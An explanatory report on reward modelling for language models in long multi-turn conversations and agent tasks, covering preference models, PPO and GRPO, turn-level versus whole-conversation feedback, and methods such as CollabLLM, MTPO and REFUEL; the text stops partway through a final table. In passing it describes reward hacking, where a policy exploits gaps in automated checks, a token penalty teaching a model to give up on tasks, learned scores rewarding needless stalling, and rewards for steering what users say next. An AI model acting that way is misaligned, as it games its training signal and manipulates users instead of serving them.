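# Reward modelling for language models in long, multi-turn interactions

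## Reward models, and what changes when an interaction has many turns

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to a language model's output. During training, the language model writes text, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring text more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scored attempts rather than worked examples. The best-known early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes its three steps: fine-tune a model on human demonstrations, train a reward model on human comparisons of outputs, then run reinforcement learning against the reward model.

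In those years, reward models usually scored a single reply of moderate length. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training methods trace outcomes to their causes, gives a length of around 500 tokens (word fragments). Language models now also hold long conversations and work through tasks such as repairing a program, where they run a command, read the output and decide what to do next. The scoring methods built for single replies apply only partly to these longer interactions.

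In this report, the policy is the language model being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing the next message or action. A turn is one message or tool call by the policy and the response from the user or environment. A trajectory is the full record of one conversation or one attempt at a task, and a rollout is a trajectory that the policy generates during training.

### Learning a score from comparisons

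Preference reward models learn from choices. A person reads a prompt and two outputs, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model, typically a language model whose last layer puts out a single number in place of a next word, scores both. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns the two scores into a predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

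Here r(A) is the score of output A. If A and B have equal scores, the model predicts that a person will choose A half the time. If r(A) is 1.5 and r(B) is 0.5, the difference is 1 and the model predicts that a person will choose A about 73% of the time.

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.31, and the update raises r(A) and lowers r(B) a little. If the person chose B, to which the model had given only 27%, the loss is 1.31, and the update lowers r(A) and raises r(B) nearly three times as strongly. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle at values that predict people's choices about as well as the model can.

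The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself, and adding 10 to both scores leaves every prediction unchanged. Because A and B answer the same prompt, the comparisons also don't determine how scores under different prompts relate to each other. This is harmless when each prompt gets one reply, but it is a problem when adding up scores over a conversation, because each turn has a different history and so, in effect, a different prompt.

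### Training the policy on the scores

The basic tool is the policy gradient. The policy produces an output, the output receives a score, and the algorithm estimates the advantage by subtracting a baseline, roughly the score the policy was expected to get. The update changes the log-probability of the output in proportion to the advantage, so better-than-expected outputs become more likely and worse ones less likely. In preference training, developers usually also subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because a reward model is unreliable on text unlike anything its raters compared.

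Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2017, limits how much the policy can gain from moving far on one batch of samples. For each action, PPO divides the new probability by the probability at the time of sampling, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. It removes the incentive to move the ratio further outside a narrow band, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. With that band, making an action with a positive advantage more than 20% likelier brings no further gain. The baseline comes from a second network that learns to predict the score from each point in the text. Zhang notes that the quality of these predictions for language models is still debated.

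Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, does not use the second network. The policy attempts the same prompt several times, and a rollout's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of its group. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and receive a reward of 1, while the others receive 0. The mean is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes the figures 1.73 and −0.58. If all eight succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no reward signal for training the policy. In the basic method, every token of a rollout gets the same advantage, regardless of how much it contributed to the result.

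Neither algorithm depends on where the score comes from. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, learned to reason largely through GRPO, with a score that came from checking whether the final answer was right, not from a preference model.

### One choice or a sequence of choices

The single-reply setting is formally a contextual bandit, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. In each round, a gambler sees some information, pulls one lever and collects a payout. Here the prompt is the information, the whole reply is the lever and the score is the payout. Because a reply doesn't affect which prompt comes next, the best policy gives each prompt its highest-scoring reply, and each reply can be judged in isolation.

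A long interaction needs a richer model, the Markov decision process. At turn t, the world is in a state s_t and the policy takes an action a_t. The next state depends on the action and on chance, and the policy may receive a reward r_t. By definition, the state contains everything in the past that is relevant to the future, but the policy seldom sees all of it. A coding agent reads the output of the commands it ran, but not every file they touched. An assistant reads a user's messages and has to infer what the user already knows. Theorists call this setting a partially observable Markov decision process. Zhang uses it to model multi-turn tasks, treating the policy's complete response at each turn as the action.

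Zhang describes a single reply as a decision process too, with each token as an action. The two accounts of a single reply are compatible. In the token-level version, the visible next state is just the text so far plus one more token, with no outside response in between. Between the turns of an agent's task, however, a web page may change, a tool may fail or a user may lose patience, so the same action can lead to quite different states.

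What the policy should maximise is then the return, the sum of rewards from a given turn to the end:

G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. Even a small difference in γ matters over many turns. With γ at 0.99, a success at turn 64 counts for only 53% of its full value at turn 1, while with γ at 1 it counts in full.

The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onwards under the current policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in that state and then follows the policy. The advantage of the action is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). For example, suppose an agent is facing a broken program. One time in three it starts by running the failing test, and then goes on to fix the program 60% of the time. Otherwise it edits the code on a guess and succeeds 30% of the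 time. With a reward of 1 for a fix, the value of the starting state is 0.4. Running the test has an advantage of 0.2 and guessing has an advantage of −0.1, although neither action has fixed the program yet. These numbers depend on the policy, so an agent that was better at recovering from its own bad edits would lose less by guessing.

The example also shows that GRPO's group mean estimates the value of the starting state. By turn 30 an attempt may be nearly won or nearly lost, but the group mean does not reflect this.

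An outcome reward is a single score for how the whole trajectory ended, such as whether the repaired program passes its tests or the customer's booking is correct. A process reward is a score given to a turn or step before the outcome is known, such as a mark for finding the faulty function. It is a number the designer adds to the return, not a value or an advantage, and it may or may not track the chance of success.

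Even a small term in the return can change what a policy learns. The AI company Reflection penalised its model Beam for using unnecessary tokens. In *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, Marshall (2026) reports that Reflection's chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, warned that a model under a naive penalty of this kind "will just learn to not solve the task". This could happen if an attempt succeeds one time in ten, for a reward of 1, and always incurs a token penalty of 0.15. Trying then has an expected return of −0.05, while giving up at once has a return of about zero. According to Antonoglou, Reflection addressed the problem with a very large amount of reinforcement learning, enough for the model to learn both to solve tasks and to use few tokens.

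### How long the interactions are, and how much training they take

The horizon of an interaction is the number of turns before the consequences that matter arrive. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, define it similarly, as the number of sequential decisions a task requires. They distinguish it from context length, the amount of text a model can attend to at once, because software around the model can carry a long task through a short context by summarising earlier steps. They also distinguish an attempt at a task from a session with a user. One session may contain several tasks or none, and one task may span several sessions, so someone has to decide where a trajectory begins and ends before it can be scored.

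For tasks that involve tools, Zhang gives a typical range of 10 to more than 100 turns, with total lengths that routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one setup built on SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix reported problems in real software, the average was about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, or about 2,000 tokens a turn, roughly four times the size of an InstructGPT reply. An interaction can also be long without having many turns. DeepSeek's R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on hard competition mathematics, all in a single generation with no outside response.

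Tasks are also getting harder in a way that turn counts do not capture. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon", which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. It does not measure how long the agent itself runs, which is typically several times less. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, put the time horizon at around 50 minutes for leading models in March 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added to its list in August 2025, had a time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving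 rapidly*, wrote that public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The tasks behind the time horizons are mostly software work with checkable answers. In January METR (2026) noted that none of the tasks in its suite involved multi-turn interaction with a human, so the trend is much weaker evidence about long conversations than about agents with tools.

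Computing has shifted in the same direction. In June 2025 SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and AI, still described laboratories' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In the firm's later estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, which Lambert reproduces, post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% of all computing at the start of 2024 to 55% in the last quarter of 2026, while pre-training falls from 67% to 7%.

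Figures for individual models fit that pattern. Lambert calculates that reinforcement learning took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pre-training for DeepSeek's R1, more than 1.7 times as many for Beam in October 2026, and roughly four times as many for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small a month later. The Inkling figure is partly a guess because the company did not publish its GPU count. GPU-hours somewhat overstate how much computation reinforcement learning uses, since the chips spend much of that time generating rollouts and do less arithmetic per hour. Marshall reports that Beam's run produced more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks on 10,500 GPUs, which comes to about four GPU-minutes per rollout.

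### What length makes difficult

A pass-or-fail outcome carries at most one bit of information, whether the trajectory had one turn or 64. Working out how much each turn contributed to the outcome is the problem of credit assignment. In Zhang's example, a single wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. Chen and colleagues find that, across the literature on long tasks, outcome-only signals become less informative as the horizon grows, and researchers respond by creating denser signals for individual steps. Those signals need their own source, and a step that looks sensible may have contributed nothing to the result.

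Reliable feedback is scarce even for the outcome. If a person took five minutes to read and score each of Beam's 100 million rollouts, the job would take more than 4,000 working years. The scores therefore have to come from programs or other models, and both can miss what a careful reader would catch. METR found that agents' measured performance drops substantially when the scoring is holistic rather than algorithmic. Training against a check with such gaps can teach a policy to exploit them, which is called reward hacking. In an open-ended conversation, there may be no program that can score the result, and the person best placed to judge it may learn only weeks later whether the advice was good.

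The standard formulas also assume that people's preferences don't change. A Bradley-Terry model fits one fixed scoring function to all its comparisons. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer the fuller of two answers in January and only 30% do in June. A model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons from each month will give the two answers the same score, which doesn't match the raters' preferences in either month. Preferences can also change within one long interaction. A user who wanted brief answers at turn 2 may want detail by turn 40, and the policy's own messages may have contributed to the change.

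## Scoring one reply at a time

The simplest way to use a single-reply reward model on a conversation is to treat each turn as a separate contextual bandit problem. The history so far is the prompt, the next reply is the action, and the reward doesn't include anything that happens after that reply.

### Collecting preferences turn by turn

Anthropic built an early and widely used dataset of this kind. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a language model about any text-based task. At each of the model's turns, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more helpful and honest one. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The company collected 44,000 helpfulness comparisons with its first model,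 52,000 with replies that an early reward model had preselected, and 22,000 with models that had gone through reinforcement learning.

Bai and colleagues trained the reward model on pairs of replies to the same conversation history. For reinforcement learning, they used the histories from that data as prompts and added 369,000 prompts written by a language model, so only about 27% of the prompts came from the crowdworkers' conversations. The policy wrote one response to each prompt, and the reward model scored it. Each attempt ended there, before any user could answer, so the training contained no information about how a reply affects the next turn.

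The reward model was slightly more accurate on opening turns, and its accuracy then stayed nearly level as conversations grew longer. The labels were noisy. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Because the chosen reply continues the chat, raters' choices also determine which conversation histories the data contain. In a separate dataset about harmful requests, workers picked the more harmful reply, so the conversations became more harmful. Bai and colleagues concluded that, beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request looks like.

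Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed in *MUSIC* that widely used preference datasets still consist mostly of single-turn pairs, or of longer conversations that differ only in the final turn. This is because comparing two long conversations with subtle differences throughout takes much more work than comparing two replies.

### The argument that this is short-sighted

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, object to treating each turn as its own problem. Their objection can be set out as follows:

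1. A rater who compares two replies to the same history reports which one is better as it stands.
2. A reward model that fits these comparisons therefore scores immediate quality.
3. Training on each turn separately pushes the policy towards the reply with the highest immediate quality.
4. In some conversations a different reply would lead to a better final result, because it changes what the user says next.
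5. In those conversations, the training makes the policy worse at achieving what the user wanted.

In an invented example, a user asks for a cover letter without naming the job. The policy can write a generic letter at once or ask what the job is. Raters who see only these two replies prefer the letter 70% of the time, so a Bradley-Terry model scores it about 0.85 higher. But the user ends up with a letter they can send in only 40% of conversations when the policy writes the generic letter first, compared with 80% when it asks about the job first.

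If the policy starts out asking half the time, it succeeds in 60% of conversations. Turn-level training pushes it towards always writing the letter, so its average score rises while its success rate falls towards 40%. It would have succeeded in 80% of conversations if it had always asked. More raters wouldn't help, because the reward model would only predict the 70% more precisely.

Shani and colleagues give a similar case, in which a chatbot lacks the information to answer well. They argue that a rater can hardly tell whether the chatbot should ask a question or answer directly without seeing how the user reacts and what the chatbot does next.

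### What raters are judging

The argument assumes that raters judge replies by their immediate quality, but they may not. A rater who has used chatbots may prefer the question because they expect the generic letter to be useless. Their preference then reflects how they expect the conversation to go after the reply, so it is closer to an advantage than to a reward.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, put both possibilities into mathematical form. Their models cover choices between two segments, or stretches of a trajectory. In the partial-return model, a person adds up the rewards inside each segment:

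P(segment 1 preferred) = sigmoid(sum of rewards in 1 − sum of rewards in 2)

In the regret model, a person judges how far each segment falls short of the best possible decisions:

P(segment 1 preferred) = sigmoid(regret of 2 − regret of 1)

regret of a segment = sum over its turns of [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)]

The stars mark values under the best possible policy, so each term is how much less an action is worth than the best one available. In the cover-letter example, with a reward of 1 for success, V* is 0.8. The question is optimal, so its regret is 0, and the generic letter's regret is 0.4. The regret model predicts that about 60% of raters will choose the question, whereas the example assumed 30%.

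Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, and in the other it escapes a crash with a scrape. The partial-return model ranks the first clip higher, because only the scrape has been penalised so far. The regret model ranks the second higher, as most people probably would. The ambiguity comes from judging the clips before the task ends. If both segments start from the same state and run to the end of the task, with no chance involved, the two models agree.

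Knox and colleagues tested which model fits people better by collecting crowdworkers' choices about a delivery game on a grid. The regret model predicted the choices better, and the rewards learned with it produced policies that matched people's interests better. This is only indirect evidence about chat, because the regret model assumes that people recognise the best action, and a bad move on a grid is much easier to spot than a reply that will confuse a user three turns later. Knox and colleagues accept that the assumption is less true where people lack expertise.

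If the regret model does hold for chat, the usual training method is better founded than it looks. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that training each turn separately amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0, which they call "an unexplained decision" for a multi-turn assistant. Under the regret model, however, the same code produces a score that approximates the optimal advantage, which already accounts for future reward, so picking the highest-scoring reply at each turn is the right long-term strategy.

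The interpretation matters when a developer treats the scores as rewards and adds them up over a conversation. This is harmless with exact optimal advantages, because the best action always scores 0 and no sequence can total more than 0. Learned scores may not have this property, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so every score may be too high or too low by the same constant.

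In the cover-letter example, the question and the tailored letter that follows it should each score 0, and the generic letter −0.4. If every score is 0.5 too low, asking and then writing totals −1.0, against −0.9 for the generic letter, so the policy learns not to ask. If every score is 0.5 too high, asking and then writing totals 1.0. Adding five needless questions, each with a true score of −0.1, raises that total to 3.0, so the policy learns to stall. Choosing the highest-scoring reply at each turn avoids both errors, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which reply scores highest.

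In the 2023 paper, the two uses of the scores performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. In 73 of those 75, which use did better depended, as predicted, on whether going round in a loop raised the total learned score. Adding examples in which the task is over and every further step scores zero reduced the bias but did not remove it.

The available evidence suggests that ordinary preference labels for chat don't adequately reflect how a reply affects later turns. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) collected preferences after a simulated next turn. On question answering, models trained on these labels did better than models trained on standard single-turn labels, and they learned to decide when a question was worth asking. The extra turn should have added little if single-turn labels had already reflected those effects.

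What raters judge also depends on their instructions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested whether training people in a chosen preference model, or rewording the question, would move them towards that model. Rewording had significant effects only for certain preference models in certain settings, but developers can still ask raters to consider a reply's later effects.

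### Scoring a reply by what follows it

A developer can simulate the rest of a conversation instead of relying on raters to imagine it. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) built a training method on this idea in *CollabLLM*.

The policy writes a candidate reply to a conversation history, then a user simulator, a language model prompted to play the user, answers it. The simulator has access to the user's goal, such as a finished article, but is instructed to start with vague requests, put in little effort and occasionally make mistakes. The policy and the simulator continue for up to two more turns. The procedure produces three such continuations for each candidate.

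Each of the resulting conversations gets a score with three parts. The first measures success, for example by comparing the final document with a target. The second is a length penalty, which reaches its maximum of 1 at 2,000 tokens in the coding and mathematics tasks. The third is a judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was. The judge is a general language model prompted to score outputs. The candidate's reward is the average score over the three conversations.

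This average estimates Q, cut off after two further turns. It depends on how the current policy would follow up, whereas regret assumes the best possible follow-up, so a clarifying question scores low if the policy then ignores the answer. The estimate is also noisy. In the cover-letter example, if only success counted, an average over three continuations would rank the question above the generic letter 75% of the time, tie 19% of the time and get the order wrong 6% of the time.

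Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways. The results below are for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. Simulated conversations determined which reply was better, and the policy kept generating new candidate replies as it trained. The comparison includes the original model prompted to ask questions.

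| Task and measure (0–100) | Original model | With prompt to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document editing, similarity to target | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding, pass rate | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Hard mathematics, accuracy | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Document editing, interactivity | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |

Wu and colleagues report an average gain of 18.5% in task performance over the prompted model, or 2 to 4 points here. The gain in interactivity is much larger, but a high rating is less surprising there because the training reward included a judge's rating of engagement.

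Wu and colleagues tested short-sightedness more directly in a narrower experiment on document editing. They compared rewards that covered the next one, two or three turns with rewards for the immediate reply alone, including one that used the same three-part score without look-ahead. Looking ahead gave better documents, shorter conversations and more interaction. They chose two turns as the best balance between benefit and computation, so the reward doesn't count effects that take longer to appear.

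One of their coding conversations closely resembles the cover-letter example. A user wanted a function to split a text file into words. One reply supplied code at once, with unrequested steps such as removing common words, and the final program was wrong. The other asked about the user's preferences and led to a correct program. A judge that scored only the helpfulness of the reply rated the immediate code higher. Scoring that looked two or three turns ahead strongly favoured the question.

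The training also made the policy ask clarifying questions when it didn't need to. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it answered only 72% of unambiguous questions directly, down from 90%.

In a user study, 201 crowdworkers each wrote a document with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. The prompted model was slower than the original, and one participant complained that it asked the same questions "over and over".

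Participants received $10 per conversation, which shows why the training used simulated users. The three training sets contain 7,457 turns. Hiring people to play the user for two candidate replies at each turn, with three two-turn continuations of each reply, would have cost about $110,000 at the same rate per turn. Simulation is far cheaper, but its scores are reliable only to the extent that the simulator behaves like real users.

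### Whether conversation is a separate ability

If training on single replies leaves something out, models should do worse when a task is spread over a conversation than when it is given in one message. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this with 600 instructions from six kinds of task, including coding, database queries and elementary mathematics. They split each instruction into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. For example, the user began a problem about making snowballs by asking only "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and gave the numbers later.

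Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance fell by an average of 39% when models received an instruction in pieces over a conversation instead of all at once. The rewording doesn't explain the drop, since models kept about 95% of their performance when they received all the pieces in one message. Scores at the 90th percentile of repeated runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled.

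Laban and Hayashi attribute the failures to models proposing full solutions too early, filling gaps with assumptions and then building on their own wrong answers. Repeating all earlier information at every turn raised GPT-4o's score only from 59 to 65, compared with 93 when it was given the full instruction. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, declined about as much as the others.

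Short-sighted rewards would encourage models to answer too early, but the experiment did not vary how the models were trained, so it can't establish whether such rewards caused the early answers. The experiment also used artificial users, and Laban and Hayashi think real conversations are probably harder because a real user may never supply all the information.

*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) removes missing information as a factor. Its conversations have up to eight user messages on related topics, and the last message makes sense by itself. A judge compares a model's reply to that message with and without the earlier conversation. A win rate of 50% for the reply with history would mean that the history makes no difference. Nine of the ten models scored below that, including GPT-5.2 at 47.6%, GPT-5 Chat at 40.2% and the open model Olmo 3.1 32B at 34.0%. Both tests predate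 the models released in the second half of 2026.

Part of this gap came from too few long histories in training rather than from short-sighted scoring. When Graf and colleagues added 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations to the preference data for the smaller Olmo 3 7B, its win rate rose from 35.0% to 41.2%, with little change on single-turn tests. The added pairs were still turn-level comparisons of replies to the final message, only with longer histories.

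### When turn-by-turn scoring is enough

Laban and Hayashi also found that quality did not drop when two models translated a ten-sentence document in conversation, receiving two new sentences at each turn. The models could translate each part without revising what came before. In tasks like this, a reply that is good on its own also contributes well to the whole, so scoring each reply separately should lose little.

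When turns depend on each other, scoring replies separately can still work if raters correctly predict how each reply will affect later turns and the policy follows up as they expect. This is plausible when a user asks for a cover letter without naming the job, but much less so when a plan's flaws appear twenty turns later. A developer may also choose to score replies without counting their effects on later turns, as a safeguard, because the policy then gets no reward for steering what the user says next.

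## Comparing whole conversations

A developer can let the conversation finish and collect one judgement of the whole, instead of asking raters to predict a reply's later effects. The reward then comes at the end and can reflect the effects of every turn. Researchers who built telephone services used such rewards long before language models could hold a conversation.

### Early scores for whole dialogues

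In the 1990s, researchers compared two automated train-timetable services. One service confirmed each detail with a separate question. It completed more requests correctly, but its dialogues were about twice as long, and the researchers couldn't tell whether accuracy or speed mattered more. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed settling such questions with users' own satisfaction ratings. Their performance score has this form:

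performance = α × success − (w_1 × cost_1 + w_2 × cost_2 + …)

The success score measures how many of the required details, such as the departure city, were communicated correctly, corrected for chance agreement. The penalties can include the number of utterances and of repairs after a misunderstanding. Linear regression finds the weights for success and the penalties that best predict the satisfaction ratings.

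Researchers later used this score as a reward for training dialogue policies, but its weights depend on who gave the ratings. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes a test in which a model fitted to novice users failed to predict the scores given by experienced ones.

The formula also requires knowing what the user wanted, which is rarely possible outside a test. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) therefore trained a model on callers' ratings to predict whether a dialogue had succeeded. The callers used a telephone system that gave information about restaurants in Cambridge. Each dialogue earned 20 points if it succeeded and lost one point per turn whether or not it did.

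The ratings were noisy. In one example, a paid tester who had to ask for a restaurant's phone number and address forgot the address but still rated the call a success. Callers also dislike staying on the line to give feedback. Su and colleagues used a neural network to compress each finished dialogue into 64 numbers. A statistical model called a Gaussian process used these numbers to estimate the probability of success and the uncertainty of that estimate, allowing for errors in the ratings. The system asked the caller for a rating only when the estimate was too uncertain, and otherwise used the model's prediction as the reward. This substantially reduced the number of ratings needed.

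The designers still chose the 20 points for success and the one-point penalty per turn. Under this formula, a success after 30 turns scores −10, which is lower than the −5 for a failure after five turns. Asking people which of two dialogues is better avoids setting such numbers by hand. Su and colleagues mention a 2012 project that did this, but considered it too costly for real applications.

### Preferences between finished conversations

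Shani and colleagues returned to whole-dialogue comparisons with language models. In their setup, two conversations start from the same prompt and run to the end, and a rater picks the better one. They call this a preference between final states, where a final state contains the complete conversation.

The simplest way to use these preferences is to fit a Bradley-Terry model to complete conversations. The model gives each conversation a single score, which becomes the outcome reward for reinforcement learning. Shani and colleagues call this multi-turn RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The method assumes that one scale can represent everyone's choices.

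That assumption can fail. Suppose raters prefer lectures to quizzes 70% of the time, quizzes to experiments 70% of the time, and experiments to lectures 70% of the time. With equal numbers of each comparison, a Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. No single style is best, since each one loses to another. But a teacher who picks a style at random for each lesson wins half of the comparisons against any fixed style or any mix of the three.

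Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. The players here are two policies, each trying to produce the preferred conversation. Shani and colleagues look for the policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible:

π* = argmax over π of [min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)]

P(π preferred to π′) is the probability that a rater prefers a conversation by π to one by π′. Because the game is symmetric, both players can use the same equilibrium policy, and no other policy beats it more than half the time. Shani and colleagues add the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model (the reference policy) and prove that the game with this penalty has exactly one equilibrium.

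Their algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), needs to know how a reply in the middle of a conversation affects the final comparison. Leaving out the penalty, it uses this quantity:

Q(s_t, a_t) = expected probability that the finished conversation is preferred to one by π′

The expectation is conditional on the policy giving reply a_t after history s_t and then continuing as usual. The comparison policy π′ starts from the opening prompt, not from s_t. In training, π′ is the current policy, so the model's own conversations are compared with each other.

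Starting the opposing conversation from the beginning matters when a conversation has already gone wrong. Suppose a teacher has lectured for four turns and the student has stopped listening. The whole lesson beats a fresh one 30% of the time if the teacher switches to an activity, and 10% of the time if the lecture continues. Comparing the two replies with each other would show only that the activity is better. The Q-values also show that both options are worse than an average lesson, so training makes the earlier lecturing less likely too.

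At each step, MTPO updates the probability of every reply:

new π(a | s) ∝ μ(a | s)^(αη) × π(a | s)^(1−αη) × exp(η Q(s, a))

Here μ is the reference policy, α sets how strongly the policy stays near it, and η is the step size. Suppose two replies are equally likely and have Q-values of 0.6 and 0.4. If we ignore the reference policy and set η to 1, their probabilities become 55% and 45%.

Shani and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the equilibrium if the Q-values are exact, with an error bound proportional to 1/t after t updates. With language models, they have to estimate the Q-values. A preference model trained beforehand compares pairs of conversations generated by the current policy, and a second network predicts the value at each turn. A variant called MTPO-τ uses a blend of the current and reference policies for self-play. Shani and colleagues suspect that the blend helps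 by keeping the two conversations in each pair different enough to be informative.

### Lessons and car sales

To test the method, Shani and colleagues built Education Dialogue, in which a teacher model explains a topic to a student model. The student prefers to learn in a particular way, such as through hands-on activities, but the teacher doesn't know this at the start. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the initial conversations and chose the better lesson in each training pair. The instructions it was given favoured clear, enthusiastic teaching and active participation, "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic". The results therefore measure teaching style more than learning.

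The single-turn baseline took some account of later turns, because Gemini had to choose which of two possible replies would lead to a better interaction. The table shows how often a judge preferred the first method's lessons to the second's. Flan-T5, a smaller model, judged 1,600 lessons per comparison, and Gemini Ultra judged 1,000.

| First method against second | Flan-T5 judge | Gemini judge, 770-million-parameter teacher | Gemini judge, 3-billion-parameter teacher |
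|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 60% | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO-τ against single-turn RLHF | 65% | 72% | at least 93% |
| MTPO-τ against multi-turn RLHF | 59% | 71% | 86% |

Conversation-level feedback won every comparison, even though the single-turn judge was told to think ahead. Another baseline finished the conversation after each candidate reply and compared the results. With RLHF, this did no better than asking Gemini to predict each reply's effects, winning 48.5% of head-to-head comparisons. Shani and colleagues suggest that such estimates become biased as the policy changes during training. CollabLLM may have limited this problem by using fresh candidates.

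Gemini labelled the training pairs and judged two of the three sets of results, so the large margins show that the policy learned Gemini's preferences. Shani and colleagues say this was the aim. The margins do not show whether students or teachers would agree with Gemini.

In the Car Dealer experiment, a model tries to sell a car for as much as possible, so the sale price is the true reward. A high opening price may look like a bad move by itself but still be part of a good bargaining strategy. Shani and colleagues turned prices into preferences with a Bradley-Terry formula and compared four ways of training the dealer.

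| Training signal | Average price-based reward |
|---|---|
| Actual price, standard reinforcement learning | 58.4 |
| Preferences calculated from actual prices, MTPO | 57.1 |
| Reward model learned from preferences, multi-turn RLHF | 53.2 |
| Preference model learned from preferences, MTPO | 58.6 |

MTPO trained on comparisons did about as well as standard reinforcement learning trained on the price itself. Its lead over multi-turn RLHF is harder to explain, because the preferences were generated with a Bradley-Terry formula, as RLHF assumes. Shani and colleagues suggest that a preference model may generalise better to conversations unlike its training data. If so, better generalisation, rather than the equilibrium, may also explain part of MTPO's advantage on lessons.

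### Comparing two futures from the same point

MTPO's value network takes up memory and makes training more complex. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, avoid it with a method called REFUEL. It uses an existing reward model to score complete conversations and works as follows:

1. The current policy holds a conversation with a simulated user.
2. The algorithm picks a turn at random and returns to it, which only requires giving the policy the earlier messages again.
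3. The policy writes another reply at that turn and continues to the end.
4. The reward model scores both finished conversations.
5. The algorithm adjusts the policy so that the change in the two replies' relative probability matches the difference in scores.

The difference in scores is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the difference between the two replies' Q-values. If R and R′ are the scores that follow replies a and a′, the update aims for:

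(1/η) × [ln(π_new(a) / π_old(a)) − ln(π_new(a′) / π_old(a′))] = R − R′

This target comes from the best policy under a penalty for moving away from the old one. That policy multiplies each reply's old probability by exp(ηQ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The scaling factor is hard to calculate, but it is the same for both replies, so it cancels when we compare them. For example, if the scores are 0.8 and 0.5 and η is 1, the odds of the better reply should rise by a factor of 1.35. Two replies that were equally likely would move to about 57% and 43%.

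REFUEL also addresses covariate shift, a mismatch between the data a model is trained on and the data it receives in use. Single-turn methods often take conversation histories from a dataset that another model helped to write. In use, the policy has to continue from its own earlier replies, including its mistakes, and these replies may look quite different from those in the dataset.

Gao and colleagues separated the effect of using the policy's own histories from the effect of looking ahead. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model simulating the user. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's conversations with the original model's, so a 50% win rate means no improvement. The table gives the average win rate over five turns for four versions that use the same kind of update.

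| Source of conversation histories | Training on the last reply only | Training on the rest of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Existing dataset | 51.5% | 54.2% |
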